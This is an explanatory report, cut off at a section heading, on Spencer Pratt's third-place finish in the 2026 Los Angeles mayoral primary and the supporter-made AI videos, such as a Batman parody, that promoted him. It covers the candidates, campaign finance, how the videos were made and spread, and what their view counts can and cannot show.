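# Spencer Pratt's 2026 Los Angeles mayoral defeat and the AI videos behind his campaign

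## Who was Spencer Pratt, and what kind of election did he enter?

Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026 and finished third in the June 2 primary with 25.5% of the vote, which left him out of the November runoff. His campaign had drawn national attention, largely because of videos that supporters made with artificial intelligence, including one that cast him as Batman. Bill Scher argued in Washington Monthly that the defeat showed that cheap AI content wins views but not votes. Another interpretation is that a Republican was likely to lose in such a Democratic city regardless of the videos, and that they may have helped Pratt do better than he otherwise would have.

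Generative AI video consists of moving images, often with speech, that a model produces from a text prompt or reference pictures. It had become cheap by 2026 because a subscription to a commercial model could do work that once needed actors, sets and an effects crew. "AI slop" is a disparaging name for cheaply made AI content meant to catch attention, and Michigan Public's *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet,' but can he become mayor* (2026) used it for the videos Pratt's fans made. But Jeb Bush, the former Republican governor of Florida, thought the Batman video might be the best political ad of the year. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media in which a real person appears to say or do something that never happened. People make deepfakes to deceive or as open satire. The Batman video, which shows the sitting mayor as the Joker, is a deepfake by this definition, though few viewers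 can have mistaken it for news footage.

### From *The Hills* to the Palisades Fire

Pratt grew up in Los Angeles, the son of a dentist, and first appeared on television in 2005 in *The Princes of Malibu*, a short-lived series he had created. He became famous two years later on *The Hills*, a reality show about young people in the city. He dated Heidi Montag, one of its leads, and the show portrayed him as the reason her friendship with her roommate, Lauren Conrad, ended. Cooper (2026), in *Los Angeles may have its own Zohran*, called the part "something of a villain". Pratt and Montag married in 2009, played up the role, and published a manual called *How to Be Famous* the same year. Montag filed for divorce in 2010, and Pratt later said the couple had faked the split to help her music career. Blood and Bahr (2026), in *The rise and fall of 'The Hills' star Spencer Pratt's improbable campaign*,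 list several similar stunts, along with a company selling crystals. He also finished a political science degree at the University of Southern California in 2013, and later cited it as evidence that he could run a city.

On January 7, 2025, the Palisades Fire burned down the couple's house in Pacific Palisades, a wealthy coastal neighborhood, and Pratt's parents' house. It was the most destructive fire in the city's history, killing 12 people and destroying thousands of homes. Afterwards Pratt turned to TikTok for income and urged fans to stream Montag's 15-year-old album, *Superficial*, which reached number one on iTunes. So well before anyone made an AI video about him, he had an online following that would act when he asked.

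Pratt and other property owners sued Los Angeles and its Department of Water and Power, blaming both for the loss of their homes. He met Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, to press for an investigation of Mayor Karen Bass and Governor Gavin Newsom. In September 2025 he appeared on Capitol Hill with two Republican senators to discuss a congressional inquiry into the fire. He announced that he was running for mayor on January 7, 2026, at an event marking the fire's first anniversary.

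Bass was easy to criticize over the fire. She had been in Ghana with a presidential delegation when it started, rebuilding was slow, and critics accused her administration of watering down the fire department's report on the disaster, which she denies. Pratt's main ad of the spring, filmed with an ordinary camera, shows him on the pleasant streets where Bass and a rival candidate live, then beside an Airstream trailer on his own flattened lot. "They let my home burn down," he says. He also says he lives in the trailer. The celebrity news site TMZ soon reported that he was staying at the Hotel Bel-Air, and his campaign's filings recorded ten payments to the hotel after April 7, most of them for the candidate's travel, lodging and meals, according to the Miami Herald's *Spencer Pratt's LA mayor campaign spent more than $15,000*. Pratt responded with more videos about losing the house.

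Pratt campaigned on the fire and on disorder in the city more broadly. He accused Bass of letting the fire get out of control and made emergency management one of his issues. He said he would clear homeless encampments and compel some people with addictions or mental illness to accept treatment. In a debate in May, he said of people living on the streets, "They want fentanyl or meth." He wanted a bigger police force and a crackdown on street takeovers, in which drivers block intersections to perform stunts. He proposed moving money from nonprofits that work on homelessness to the police, and he promised criminal investigations of some of those nonprofits.

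People disagreed about how bad conditions in Los Angeles were. Blood (2026), in *LA lost more people than any American county last year*, reported on the day of the primary that crime was down and that the figures suggested some progress on homelessness. Bass campaigned on both, and on a historically low homicide rate. But encampments and rows of rusting RVs were still common, film and television jobs were leaving, and complaints about rent and prices were constant. Pratt appealed to what voters saw on their own streets, and some Democrats responded. One woman outside his election-night party told Blood and Bahr that she was a Democrat who had voted for him because of his debate performance.

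### The rules and the field

Los Angeles elects its mayor in a nonpartisan contest. Candidates run without party labels and may describe themselves on the ballot by occupation, in no more than three words. The Los Angeles City Clerk's *Primary Nominating Election Certified List of Candidates* (2026) has Pratt as "Community Advocate". All candidates run together in a June primary. Anyone who takes more than half the vote wins outright, and if nobody does, as The LA Local explained in its guide to the race, the top two meet in a November runoff. (California's primaries for state office work differently: there the top two go on to November even if one of them has a majority.)

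With 14 names on the ballot, an outright win was unlikely, so the practical goal in June for everyone except Bass was second place. A candidate with a loyal quarter or third of the electorate can finish second if the rest of the vote is split among many others. Winning the two-person runoff takes a majority, so a candidate with a loyal quarter needs many more supporters.

Bass, a Democrat, had been speaker of the state Assembly and a member of Congress before she became the first Black woman to lead the city. Former Vice President Kamala Harris, most of the powerful unions and most of the party establishment supported her, but she was still politically vulnerable. Ballotpedia (2026) quotes two Los Angeles Times reporters who thought she was headed for an easy second term until the fire, and then a budget crisis, hurt her chances. She became the first incumbent since 2005 to face a runoff.

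Some of the obvious challengers nevertheless stayed out. Rick Caruso, the developer who had lost to Bass in 2022, confirmed on February 5 that he would not run, and County Supervisor Lindsey Horvath said the following night that she would not run either. The deadline for declaring was noon on Saturday, February 7, according to the Los Angeles City Clerk's *City of Los Angeles Municipal Elections* (2025). Nithya Raman entered the race hours before the deadline. Raman, an urban planner on the city council since 2020, belongs to the Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing membership organization whose support had helped elect her. She had endorsed Bass less than two weeks earlier, but now ran to the mayor's left, promising more housing, less inequality and help for the entertainment industry. Her candidacy gave voters who were tired of Bass an alternative to Pratt. She took the second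 runoff place in June and won the mayor's office in November.

Two other candidates had some money or a following: Adam Miller, a technology entrepreneur, and Rae Huang, a pastor and housing organizer on the left.

### A Republican in a Democratic city

Pratt was known to be a registered Republican, even though the election had no party labels. In April 2026, Los Angeles County had 3,001,376 registered Democrats and 1,098,942 registered Republicans, a ratio of about 2.7 to one, according to the California Secretary of State's *Report of Registration as of April 3, 2026* (2026). Republicans were almost 19% of registered voters in the county, which includes many suburbs, but under 15% in the city, so the ratio of Democrats to Republicans in the city was probably three to one or higher.

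Los Angeles had last elected a Republican mayor in 1997. Caruso had left the Republican Party and become a Democrat before the 2022 election. He spent more than $100 million, most of it his own, on a campaign about public safety and still lost to Bass by nearly ten points. Pratt also campaigned on public safety, but he was still a registered Republican and had a small fraction of Caruso's money. Michael Trujillo, a Democratic strategist in the city, told Cooper in May that Pratt was well placed to survive the first round and would then "run into a big math problem".

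Pratt said little about party and called himself a common-sense outsider. In the televised debate of May 6, he denied being part of MAGA, President Donald Trump's political movement, and likened himself to Barack Obama, another community advocate who had gone into politics. Trump made it harder for Pratt to distance himself from MAGA on May 20, when he spoke up for him and said, "I heard he's a big MAGA person." Blood described the remark as a nod of approval rather than a formal endorsement, and warned that it could hurt Pratt in a city where most people outside the conservative base dislike Trump and where federal immigration raids had recently taken place.

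Pratt may have had little distance from Trump to lose. He had taken his complaints about the fire to Trump's attorney general, and Richard Grenell, a Trump envoy, had endorsed him. On May 28, five days before the vote, he was in New York to appear on *Fox & Friends*, a morning show with a largely conservative audience. He could hardly have done without these allies, since Republicans were the natural base for a second-place finish, but they were a liability with the many Democrats he would need in November.

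### The money

Pratt did not lose for lack of funds. These are the candidates' totals for the primary, from their filings with the City Ethics Commission:

| Candidate | Contributions and loans | Public matching funds | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Miller | $4.29 million | none | $4.16 million |
| Spencer Pratt | $4.00 million | none | $3.74 million |
| Karen Bass | $3.25 million | $1.26 million | $4.51 million |
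| Nithya Raman | $1.02 million | $1.26 million | $2.36 million |
| Rae Huang | $0.32 million | $0.61 million | $0.77 million |

Miller lent his campaign nearly all of its money. Among candidates who relied on donors, Pratt raised the most, about four times as much as Raman. The city pays public matching funds to candidates who join its program, and these funds narrowed that gap and put Bass ahead of Pratt in total resources.

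Pratt raised most of his money within a few weeks. He had raised nearly $540,000 by April 18, roughly level with Raman, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Over the next four weeks he took in $2.72 million, almost ten times what Bass raised in the same period, according to *Spencer Pratt leads field in mayoral campaign contributions* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story. These totals cannot show whether the AI videos caused the increase. The videos began to spread widely in early May, but the trailer ad and the televised debate fell in the same four weeks.

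Much of the enthusiasm for Pratt came from people who could not vote in Los Angeles. Only 67% of his donors listed a California address, compared with 84% of Bass's and 86% of Raman's. Residents of Los Angeles County had given Pratt at least $1.1 million by mid-May and Bass at least $2.29 million. But Bass raised about $940,000 from out of state, the same as Pratt's known total. The filings do not give addresses for gifts under $100, which made up more than $671,000 of Pratt's new money. Raman raised less than $24,000 in gifts that small, and Bass less than $2,900.

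Mike Murphy, a consultant who once advised Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, took the contributions as a sign that Pratt had a good chance of reaching the runoff. But he was puzzled that the campaign still had $1.42 million in the bank when voters were already mailing ballots, and he suspected that "the Pratt hype might be bigger than the Pratt support".

Donors could give a candidate no more than $1,800 each, so the largest sums went to independent committees, which may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a campaign. In *Airbnb, the LAPD union, a landlord giant*, LAist counted about $329,000 spent for Pratt by a committee funded largely by four business executives, and about $500,000 spent against him by the county's federation of labor. The police officers' union spent more than both combined, $1.2 million, on ads against Raman and Huang. Cooper noticed in May that one union-funded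 ad campaign attacked Pratt in terms that seemed likely to endear him to Republicans. Bass's allies may have wanted him to advance because they thought he would be the easiest opponent to beat in November.

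## Which AI videos promoted Pratt, and who made them?

People outside Pratt's campaign made most of the AI videos that promoted him. The two best-known makers, Charles Curran and Damilare Sonoiki, had both worked in film or television. Pratt reposted several of Curran's videos and posted at least one AI video that his campaign seems to have made. But in mid-May, his filmed ad with the Airstream trailer had more views on his X account than any AI video he had shared there.

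The table lists the main videos in order of release, though press reports give only rough dates for several in the middle. Platforms count a view each time a post or video appears or plays, so one person can account for many views and may live outside Los Angeles. The count for the filmed ad comes from the Los Angeles Times story *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* (2026), and the other two come from Schneid's Time article *These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign* (2026).

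| Release | Video | Maker | Pratt's part | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | "They Not Like Us" (filmed) | Pratt's campaign | Posted it | Over 14 million by May 18 |
| May 5 | "LA Is Worth Saving" (Batman) | Charles Curran | Reposted it | Over 5 million by June 3 |
| Early May | Bass in a dumpster | Latinos for Spencer Pratt | Unclear | – |
| By mid-May | *Star Wars* video | Charles Curran | Reposted it | – |
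| Mid-May | Mock Bass attack ad | Apparently Pratt's campaign | Posted it | – |
| May | "Bassura" bedtime story | Charles Curran | Unclear | – |
| May | "You Are Not Alone" (Pilates class) | Damilare Sonoiki | Unclear | Nearly 2 million by June 3 |
| May 29 | Emergency room | Damilare Sonoiki | Unclear | – |
| Just before June 2 | Mock endorsements of Bass | Damilare Sonoiki | Unclear | – |
| June 2 | "An LA Carol" | Damilare Sonoiki | Unclear | – |

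### Curran's Batman video and its sequels

"LA Is Worth Saving" runs for 99 seconds, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*. It combines Gotham City with the court of Louis XVI. The Hollywood sign burns while guards drag residents into a ballroom to plead with their rulers, as in the mob trials in *The Dark Knight Rises*. The guards wear the initials of the Democratic Socialists of America. Bass presides in the Joker's makeup, Newsom eats cake, and Kamala Harris drinks vodka from the bottle. A mother complains about homeless drug users near her children, and a man who looks a lot like Hugh Jackman begs to rebuild his burned house. Newsom answers one plea with an obscene joke about transgender migrants. Raman, shown as a puppet, suggests moving the drug users closer. Then Pratt arrives as Batman and fights the guards. A small boy throws a tomato at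 Bass, and the whole room joins in while a Calvin Harris dance track plays.

Kamala Harris endorsed Bass on Monday, May 4. Curran posted the video the next day, and the AI version of Harris says in it that she endorses Bass. Unless he guessed that the endorsement was coming, Curran wrote and generated that shot in about a day, which a director working with actors and a costume department could hardly have done.

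Curran had made films for years before he used AI. He began *See Know Evil*, a documentary about the fashion photographer Davide Sorrenti, as a student at the Savannah College of Art and Design, according to FlickList's *Charlie Curran*. The film came out in 2018. He has also shot campaigns for Nike, Google and Tommy Hilfiger and runs a production company called Menace Studio, according to Mugglehead's *AI movie trailers for ‘Titty Killer’ saga pull millions of views*. The saga is a series of parody horror trailers that Curran made with AI.

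Curran started posting AI shorts on X in January 2026. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology and politics publication, profiled him in late April, before the Batman video. By then his shorts had tens of millions of views. One of them, which re-enacted the rescue of an American airman from Iran with LEGO figures, went viral two days after the rescue. Semafor described him as living a "Roger Corman dream", after the producer known for shooting films quickly and cheaply. It reported in mid-May that he had been making Pratt videos for nine days.

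Sequels soon followed. In "Pratt Summer", firefighters, police officers and mothers celebrate a city that Mayor Pratt has already fixed, and one officer is thrilled to be allowed to arrest criminals. The *Star Wars* video casts Pratt as Luke Skywalker, racing through a ruined Los Angeles on a speeder bike. Newsom, as the evil Emperor, scolds Bass, as Darth Vader, for failing to burn the whole city down in her first term. She replies that only someone telling the truth can stop them. Another video, which Pratt also reposted, according to the Miami Herald's *Batman, AI and the LA race*, shows an AI-made Bass talking about her accomplishments as she walks past burning buildings and a homeless encampment.

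The "Bassura" video takes its name from *basura*, Spanish for trash, which Pratt had already made a nickname for the mayor. In it, a mother tells her daughter a bedtime story about a monster called Bassura, who let drug addicts take over the parks and hurt the puppies. Sanchez (2026) reported in the Epoch Times article *What Spencer Pratt's AI Videos Tell Us About Future of Election Campaigns* that by the end of May, Curran had also cast Bass as Thanos, the villain of Marvel's *Avengers* films.

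Curran's videos all tell much the same story, in which Democratic politicians are ruining Los Angeles on purpose and Pratt either rescues it or already has. Karen North, who teaches digital media at the University of Southern California, told Schneid that viewers understand a plot like Batman against the Joker "in a glance". The story leaves out nearly everything Pratt proposed to do as mayor.

Other supporters copied the approach. Latinos for Spencer Pratt posted an animated video of Pratt wheeling Bass down the street in a trash container, set to a Spanish version of the song "Take Out the Trash". Another creator parodied *Downfall*, the 2004 film about Hitler's last days, with Bass in Hitler's place. That may be the video Sanchez attributes to a producer called TBC, in which Bass sits in a bare map room among uniformed staff and laments what Pratt's AI videos have done to her campaign.

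### Sonoiki's reluctant voters

Sonoiki, who used to write for *The Simpsons* and *black-ish*, made the "You Are Not Alone" videos, which have no superheroes. In the best known, four women guiltily admit, one after another, that they are voting for Pratt as they stand around after a Pilates class. *The Creator of Viral Spencer Pratt Videos Speaks Out* (2026), published by the commentator Megyn Kelly's website, describes three other settings where he used the same joke. A group of men insist that they are "not MAGA or anything" while they explain why they support Pratt. A husband confesses to his wife in couples therapy. A mother rushes her daughter to the emergency room because the girl has started speaking up for Pratt.

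Sonoiki's videos were better suited to Pratt's election. He already had the support of most of the city's Republicans and needed Democrats, and the characters in these videos are people who would normally be embarrassed to vote for a Republican. The message to such voters is that their friends secretly agree with them. Curran's Batman video gives a Democrat who likes Newsom or Harris very little reason to keep watching.

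Sonoiki's videos became harsher in the last days before the primary. In his mock endorsements, invented Bass voters give disgraceful reasons for supporting her. One wants to keep injecting drugs in public parks, and another, in a boardroom, says more homeless people mean more donations for his nonprofit. "An LA Carol", released on primary day, adapts Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. A ghost shows Scrooge a spotless Los Angeles of ten years ago, and later ghosts show him a city in ruins. Scher describes the mock endorsements and "An LA Carol" in *Washington Monthly*.

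### Who commissioned the videos

A supporter-made video is one that the candidate's campaign did not commission, even if the candidate reposts it. Pratt's campaign said it had not commissioned "LA Is Worth Saving", and Pratt called the viral clips "fan-made" in an Instagram video he later deleted. He told CNN he was excited when anybody shared something they thought was positive, and suggested that he reposted so much material from supporters that he did not necessarily check every clip in detail.

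The videos therefore fall into three groups:

- Supporters made them and Pratt reposted them. The Batman and *Star Wars* videos belong here, as does the one of Bass walking past the fires.
- Supporters made them and posted them on their own accounts. Sonoiki's videos, the "Bassura" story and the dumpster video probably belong here, though Pratt may have reposted some of them. Scher says only that he shared "some" of the outside videos.
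- The campaign made them. The mock Bass attack ad is the one AI video that appears to fit.

In the mock attack ad, a furious man holds a crying girl's hand while houses burn behind them. He warns that a vote for Pratt is a vote for change, asks why anyone would want change when all is well, and urges people to stick with Bass. The joke probably refers to the union-funded "attack" ads that seemed likely to endear Pratt to Republicans. NBC News Clone's *AI-generated pro-Spencer Pratt mayoral campaign videos point to a new political reality*, a rewritten NBC News article, calls the video Pratt's own. Scher says only that it "appears to have been produced by the Pratt campaign". Pratt posted it on X without an AI label, then added one in a reply.

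*LA mayor's race* (Haskell, 2026) reported for the local ABC station on May 19 that Pratt's campaign was not making the AI ads, which was true of the famous ones but a little too simple. More often, the press wrongly credited Pratt with videos that other people had made. Semafor introduced "Pratt Summer" as one of the candidate's "campaign videos", and Blaze Media's *Spencer Pratt’s AI 'Star Wars' campaign ad* (2026) announced that Pratt himself had "dropped" the *Star Wars* video. A phrase like "AI-fueled campaign" also credits him with strangers' work, and it hides how much ordinary video he used. Voters may have been just as confused. Meghan Daum, a former Los Angeles Times columnist who had endorsed Pratt, warned that most undecided voters would think the AI videos were "coming directly from the campaign".

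The videos that certainly came from the campaign were mostly filmed with a camera. One is "They Not Like Us", the Airstream ad. Another opens with Bass saying that Pratt cares more about his own celebrity than about California, then cuts to his mother seeing the trailer on his burned lot for the first time and calling it "better than just dirt". Others follow his wife and son after the fire. Pratt called these videos "man-made", a joke about the AI ones.

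Less is known about who paid for the videos. CBS News' *AI video featuring LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt sparks debate* reported that Curran had not said publicly who financed "LA Is Worth Saving". When the Southern California News Group asked Pratt's campaign whether it had coordinated any of the videos with their makers, the campaign did not answer directly, and Curran's representative turned down an interview. None of this is evidence of a hidden payment. Sonoiki told Kelly that a friend who was already making such videos had encouraged him to try, and that the two of them were "doing this for fun".

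Curran could also earn money from the videos without a client. X shares revenue with people whose posts draw a large audience, and Pirate Wires reported that X had paid him $27,000 over two weeks before he started making videos about Pratt. Such payments give a filmmaker a reason to choose popular subjects, and in May many people were following the Los Angeles mayor's race.

### How a video like this is made

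Curran begins with a script. He writes the premise himself, then feeds detailed prompts into the software and edits the results, according to Mugglehead. North offered Haskell a different guess, that someone had asked for Pratt as a hero and the AI had then searched for heroes to match. A model will do that if asked, but Mugglehead describes Curran working differently, and North's guess would not explain why a script included an endorsement from the day before.

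The script has to be short. In *The Ultimate Seedance 2.0 Guide to making Viral Films*, an AI ad-maker who writes as pjace describes turning a 20-minute passage of a science fiction audiobook into a three-minute video. pjace used a language model to strip the passage down to its dialogue, then cut that to the essential lines. A political ad starts from less material, but its maker still has to decide which few lines to use.

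The maker then prepares still reference images of each character and setting, often with an image model, and attaches them to the prompts. Photographs of a public figure such as Newsom are easy to find. The video model generates each clip separately, so a written description alone tends to produce a slightly different face and costume in every shot. This applies even to Batman, whom the model can make recognizable from the name alone because its training data included many pictures of him.

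The maker then generates the video one shot at a time. Each prompt describes what happens, how the camera moves and perhaps what someone says, and the model returns a clip a few seconds long. Many clips are useless because a hand melts, a face changes or an actor looks the wrong way, so most of the labor goes into adjusting the prompt and trying again. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that the director Kévin Mendiboure needed 3,229 generations and 242 hours, or six full working weeks for one person, to make a short film called *Catacombs*. Curran's videos are shorter, and he evidently works much faster.

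Some newer models generate speech and video together. Otherwise, the maker produces the lines separately with a program that imitates a voice from recordings, then matches them to the character's mouth. Politicians are easy to imitate because so many recordings of them exist. The last stage is ordinary film editing, which the timing of the jokes depends on. The maker puts the best clips in order, trims them, and adds music, sound effects and titles.

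Curran seems to have mainly used Seedance, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. He probably made "LA Is Worth Saving" with it, though the evidence is slightly indirect. TheWrap's report on the Batman video says that Curran had earlier told The Free Press, another news outlet, that he used Seedance to create videos, but he was describing his usual practice, not this particular video. Mugglehead says that he made his horror parodies mainly with Seedance 2.0 and a rival model called Kling.

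In a city full of film workers, Pratt was sharing videos that borrowed Hollywood's characters and were probably made with Seedance 2.0, the AI tool its studios most objected to. The film industry was already angry about the tool, which ByteDance had released in February. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, accused the service of "unauthorized use of U.S. copyrighted works on a massive scale", according to Fortune's *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (2026). ByteDance kept courting filmmakers and launched the tool in the United States that spring at an event in Santa Monica, as Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads* describes.

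### What it costs

Everyone who discussed the cost of these videos agreed that AI was cheaper than filming, but hardly anyone gave a figure. North told Schneid that AI videos were much cheaper than traditional ads, and a legal analyst told Sanchez much the same about television ads. Sonoiki cited cost and speed among his reasons for using AI. Neither the Batman video nor "They Not Like Us" has a public budget, so nobody can compare their costs directly.

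The closest thing to a cost record is *How I Made a Blockbuster AI Short Film on a $125/Month Subscription*, in which DAJAI.IO, a Las Vegas musician, puts the total cost of a seven-minute film made with Seedance 2.0 at $200. At the same rate, the software for a 99-second video would cost less than $50. Curran's actual figure could easily be several times higher, since a professional may discard more shots, and the $200 excludes the musician's own time. At professional rates, Mendiboure's 242 hours would cost far more than any subscription. In Creative Bloq's *Why AI means anyone can be a filmmaker not just Hollywood insiders*, the head of Secret Level, an AI studio, said that AI is neither free nor cheap. He valued it for speed, and expected to finish an animated feature in nine months to a year instead of three years.

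Mugglehead claims that trailers and shorts which once cost hundreds of thousands of dollars now take a few hours. That may be roughly right for a ballroom full of extras in powdered wigs, but Pratt's campaign would never have filmed such a scene, so the comparison is a poor guide to what he saved. Aaroe points out in a Spectator column, *Can AI make Spencer Pratt mayor?*, that before AI the only way to show Bass as the Joker would have been to animate her, which would have taken much too long. AI makes spectacle cheap, but Pratt's most-viewed ad, "They Not Like Us", had very little of it. The ad needed little more than a candidate, a camera crew, two residential streets and a trailer. It was probably inexpensive, and, like Curran's, it cost nothing to post on X.

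A working filmmaker could cover these software costs out of pocket, which makes it less mysterious who paid Curran. Pratt's free help was mainly the time of two experienced professionals, which most mayoral candidates could not count on.

### Is it slop?

Pratt's opponents and one of his admirers called the videos slop. A spokesperson for Bass accused him of running "a campaign of AI slop and MAGA support". Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, liked Pratt's style but told Michigan Public (*Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'*, 2026) that the AI slop was "starting to get tiresome" and could backfire. People used the word freely that spring. TheWrap reported that when Los Angeles magazine published a cover story on the race, a social media user blamed its publisher for "AI slop" too.

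Critics fault AI videos despite their technical polish. BOOM's *Hollywood Is Not Cooked. You Are*, written about Seedance clips in general, grants that they look good but calls them "high-quality slop". Aaroe liked the message of the Batman video but found it tiring to look at. He described glistening surfaces, paneling that seems to have ten coats of varnish, and characters who speak in a "monotone bellow". He expected such ads to wear viewers out if campaigns overused them.

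Pirate Wires rejected the label for Curran's work a week before the Batman video appeared. It argued that the word had lost its meaning now that most videos involve some AI, and that Curran was a professional who used the software to work faster. Curran answered critics by pointing to his horror parodies: "If you think AI film can't be art then explain this." *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'* (Seitz, 2026) reported in September that other AI filmmakers stress how difficult the work is. They have an interest in saying so, but Mendiboure's thousands of discarded shots suggest the claim is true.

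People disagree partly about what "slop" means. If it means any cheap AI content made to catch attention, the Batman video probably qualifies, though many human-made political ads also fit that description apart from the AI. But people usually also mean that little effort went into the work, and Curran and Sonoiki did put effort into theirs. The Pilates video depends on a comic idea and timing that came from a writer. The Batman video is garish partly because of the software, but its cruder jokes were a choice, and a viewer who dislikes them is objecting to Curran's taste and would have the same objection to a filmed version.

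## How did the videos spread, and how did Pratt's opponents respond?

Curran posted the Batman video on X on Tuesday, May 5, and Pratt reposted it the same day. It had 3.6 million views by Wednesday, according to the Guardian article *LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt reposts scathing AI-generated ad* (Ede-Osifo, 2026). By June 3 it had 5 million, so most of those views probably came in the first day or so, four weeks before the election.

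### From Curran's account to the television news

Curran already had an audience on X, and one of his horror parodies had caught the attention of Elon Musk, who owns the platform, according to Pirate Wires. Pratt then reposted the Batman video to his more than one million followers on X. Across all platforms, he had millions of followers before he ran for office, Michigan Public reported.

People with much larger followings regularly promoted Pratt's posts. Musk, who has 240 million followers, repeatedly replied to them and shared them, as did conservative influencers such as the activist Laura Loomer and the podcasters Ben Shapiro and Benny Johnson. Several Republican politicians praised the Batman video, including Jeb Bush, Texas senator Ted Cruz and former Florida congressman Matt Gaetz. Buck Sexton, a conservative radio host, credited it with "a new era of online persuasion".

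Mike Bonin, a former Los Angeles councilman who now runs a public affairs institute at Cal State LA, thought this network was Pratt's real advantage. He told Michigan Public that candidates on the right join an online world with long experience promoting its own side, and that candidates on the left have nothing equivalent. The network could work without AI. Pratt posted his filmed Airstream ad on April 29. It had more than 10 million views within days, according to The New York Sun's *Spencer Pratt Trades Barbs With L.A. Mayoral Rival*, and Curran had not yet released the Batman video.

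News coverage carried the videos beyond X. Weigel (2026) wrote in *What Spencer Pratt’s rise can teach both parties about AI-age campaigning* that by May 13 they were impossible to miss for anyone who followed famous conservatives on X, read the New York Post or watched TMZ. Rupert Murdoch's company had launched the California Post, a West Coast edition of the Post, at about the time Pratt entered the race, and Bonin said its stories about a city in collapse supported Pratt's message. PBS's *Devastating wildfire and homelessness loom over Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass' bid* called the videos "the biggest sensation in the race", and the local ABC and Fox stations also ran stories about them. Older Los Angeles voters may have been most likely to see Pratt as Batman on local television, and X's view count doesn't include those viewers.

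Criticism also spread the videos. When Bass told CNN in mid-May that Pratt's social media had taken "a violent turn", people immediately clipped the remark and shared it as proof that the videos were working, Weigel reported.

The campaign also distributed videos through what Michigan Public called an army of clippers, freelancers who cut longer footage into short clips for social media. Most of their clips showed Pratt attacking the city's leaders. The May 6 debate gave them plenty of material. When asked about a ban on homeless encampments within 500 feet of schools, Pratt and Bass both said they supported it. Raman gave a long answer about the ordinance's structure, and Pratt expressed amazement that she would do nothing about "drug addicts with machetes in front of schools". Weigel noted that clips like these required no AI.

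Pratt also paid for publicity, spending at least $500,000 on digital advertising and billboards by mid-May, according to *Spencer Pratt leads field in mayoral campaign contributions*. His campaign could aim these ads at people in Los Angeles, but it couldn't control who saw a video that Musk reposted, and most of Musk's followers live far from the city.

### What the makers earned

Before Curran made anything about Pratt, X paid him $27,000 over two weeks, or more than $1,900 a day. The software for a short video may have cost him less than a tenth of that daily amount. There is no public figure for what the Pratt videos earned.

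Payments like these affect whom a maker tries to please. Viewers anywhere can add to Curran's audience, and many more of them live outside Los Angeles than in it. The Batman video seems well suited to a national conservative audience. Its villains include Newsom and Harris, neither of whom was running for mayor, and Marco Rubio, a former Republican senator from Florida, cheers Pratt on from behind a DJ table. A consultant trying to win over Democrats in the San Fernando Valley would have been unlikely to include Rubio, though Curran may simply have found the casting funny.

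In June, Columbia University published *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), the proceedings of a meeting of experts on cheap AI content. It describes how Alexios Mantzarlis of The Indicator, a publication that investigates online harms, classifies slop by whether it is openly artificial or deceptive, and by whether its maker wants political influence or money. Curran's videos are openly artificial. The second distinction is harder to apply because X's payments let a supporter promote Pratt and earn money with the same video.

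Some people also suspected that platforms were giving AI videos extra reach. Karen North told Schneid that AI-made content is "suspected to have a boost" on TikTok and similar services. Mark Jablonowski, who runs the progressive advertising firm DSPolitical, complained to the Los Angeles Times that platforms amplify unreal content to attract more viewers. Neither cited evidence. Weedon and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that feeds rank posts partly by how likely people are to engage with them, and that makers of AI content design it to hold attention. A video of the mayor as the Joker could do well under such a system without special treatment for AI.

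By mid-May, none of the AI videos Pratt had shared on X had matched the Airstream ad, which is a little surprising if X strongly favored AI videos. But the comparison is rough, because the ads differed in subject and timing. The figures also cover only X, while North was talking mainly about TikTok. A better test would compare many AI and filmed posts from similar accounts, or use the platforms' internal data.

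### What five million views can show

The Batman video's 5 million views on X could overstate or understate how many people saw it. The count includes repeat views and views by people who gave up after a few seconds, but it leaves out copies on other platforms and clips on television.

Many of the people who watched Pratt's videos could not vote for him. *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor’s race* pointed out that some of the view counts were larger than the city's population of 3.8 million. Even if every resident had watched the Airstream ad once, over 10 million of its 14 million views would have come from repeat viewing or people elsewhere.

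The Batman video's 5 million views are harder to break down because X does not publish views by city. Los Angeles has a little over 1% of the US population, so if the views had come evenly from across the country, about 56,000 would have come from the city. The real number was surely higher, since people in Los Angeles had more reason to care about the race, but even several times that number would be a small part of the total.

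Dividing Pratt's votes by a video's views does not measure how effective the video was. Los Angeles voters cast 853,892 votes for mayor in the primary, and the Batman video had nearly six views for every vote cast. Pratt received 217,977 of those votes, equal to 4.4% of the Batman video's views and 1.6% of the Airstream ad's. The Batman video's percentage is almost three times as high only because it had fewer views, since both percentages are based on the same vote total.

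Calculating the video's conversion rate would require knowing how many Los Angeles voters watched it, and how many of them voted for Pratt but would otherwise have stayed home or chosen somebody else. Nobody has either number. A lifelong Republican who enjoyed the Batman video and then voted for Pratt would probably have voted for him anyway.

### Where Pratt's donors lived

The New York Times reported in early June that roughly 17% of Pratt's donations came from people living in Los Angeles. If his online audience was similar to his donors, most of it was also outside the city.

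But the 17% figure makes Pratt's support look more distant than it was. Most of his donors lived in California, and "outside the city" includes Santa Monica, Malibu and Beverly Hills, which are in Los Angeles County but have their own governments. Their residents breathe the same smoke and drive the same streets as people in Los Angeles, but cannot vote for its mayor. Some people who lost houses in the Palisades Fire may also have given addresses elsewhere, as Pratt himself could have done.

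The missing addresses for gifts under $100 are another problem, because people who had just watched a funny video would probably give small amounts, wherever they lived. Bass also matched Pratt's known out-of-state total without any famous AI videos, so being a well-known incumbent can attract national money too.

Fox News (2026) reported that Pratt said many of his donors were former residents who hoped to move back, and that the money came in because people had seen him "destroy these two terrible politicians" in the debate. He had an obvious interest in crediting his debate performance, though the timing does not rule out his explanation.

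### How Bass and Raman answered

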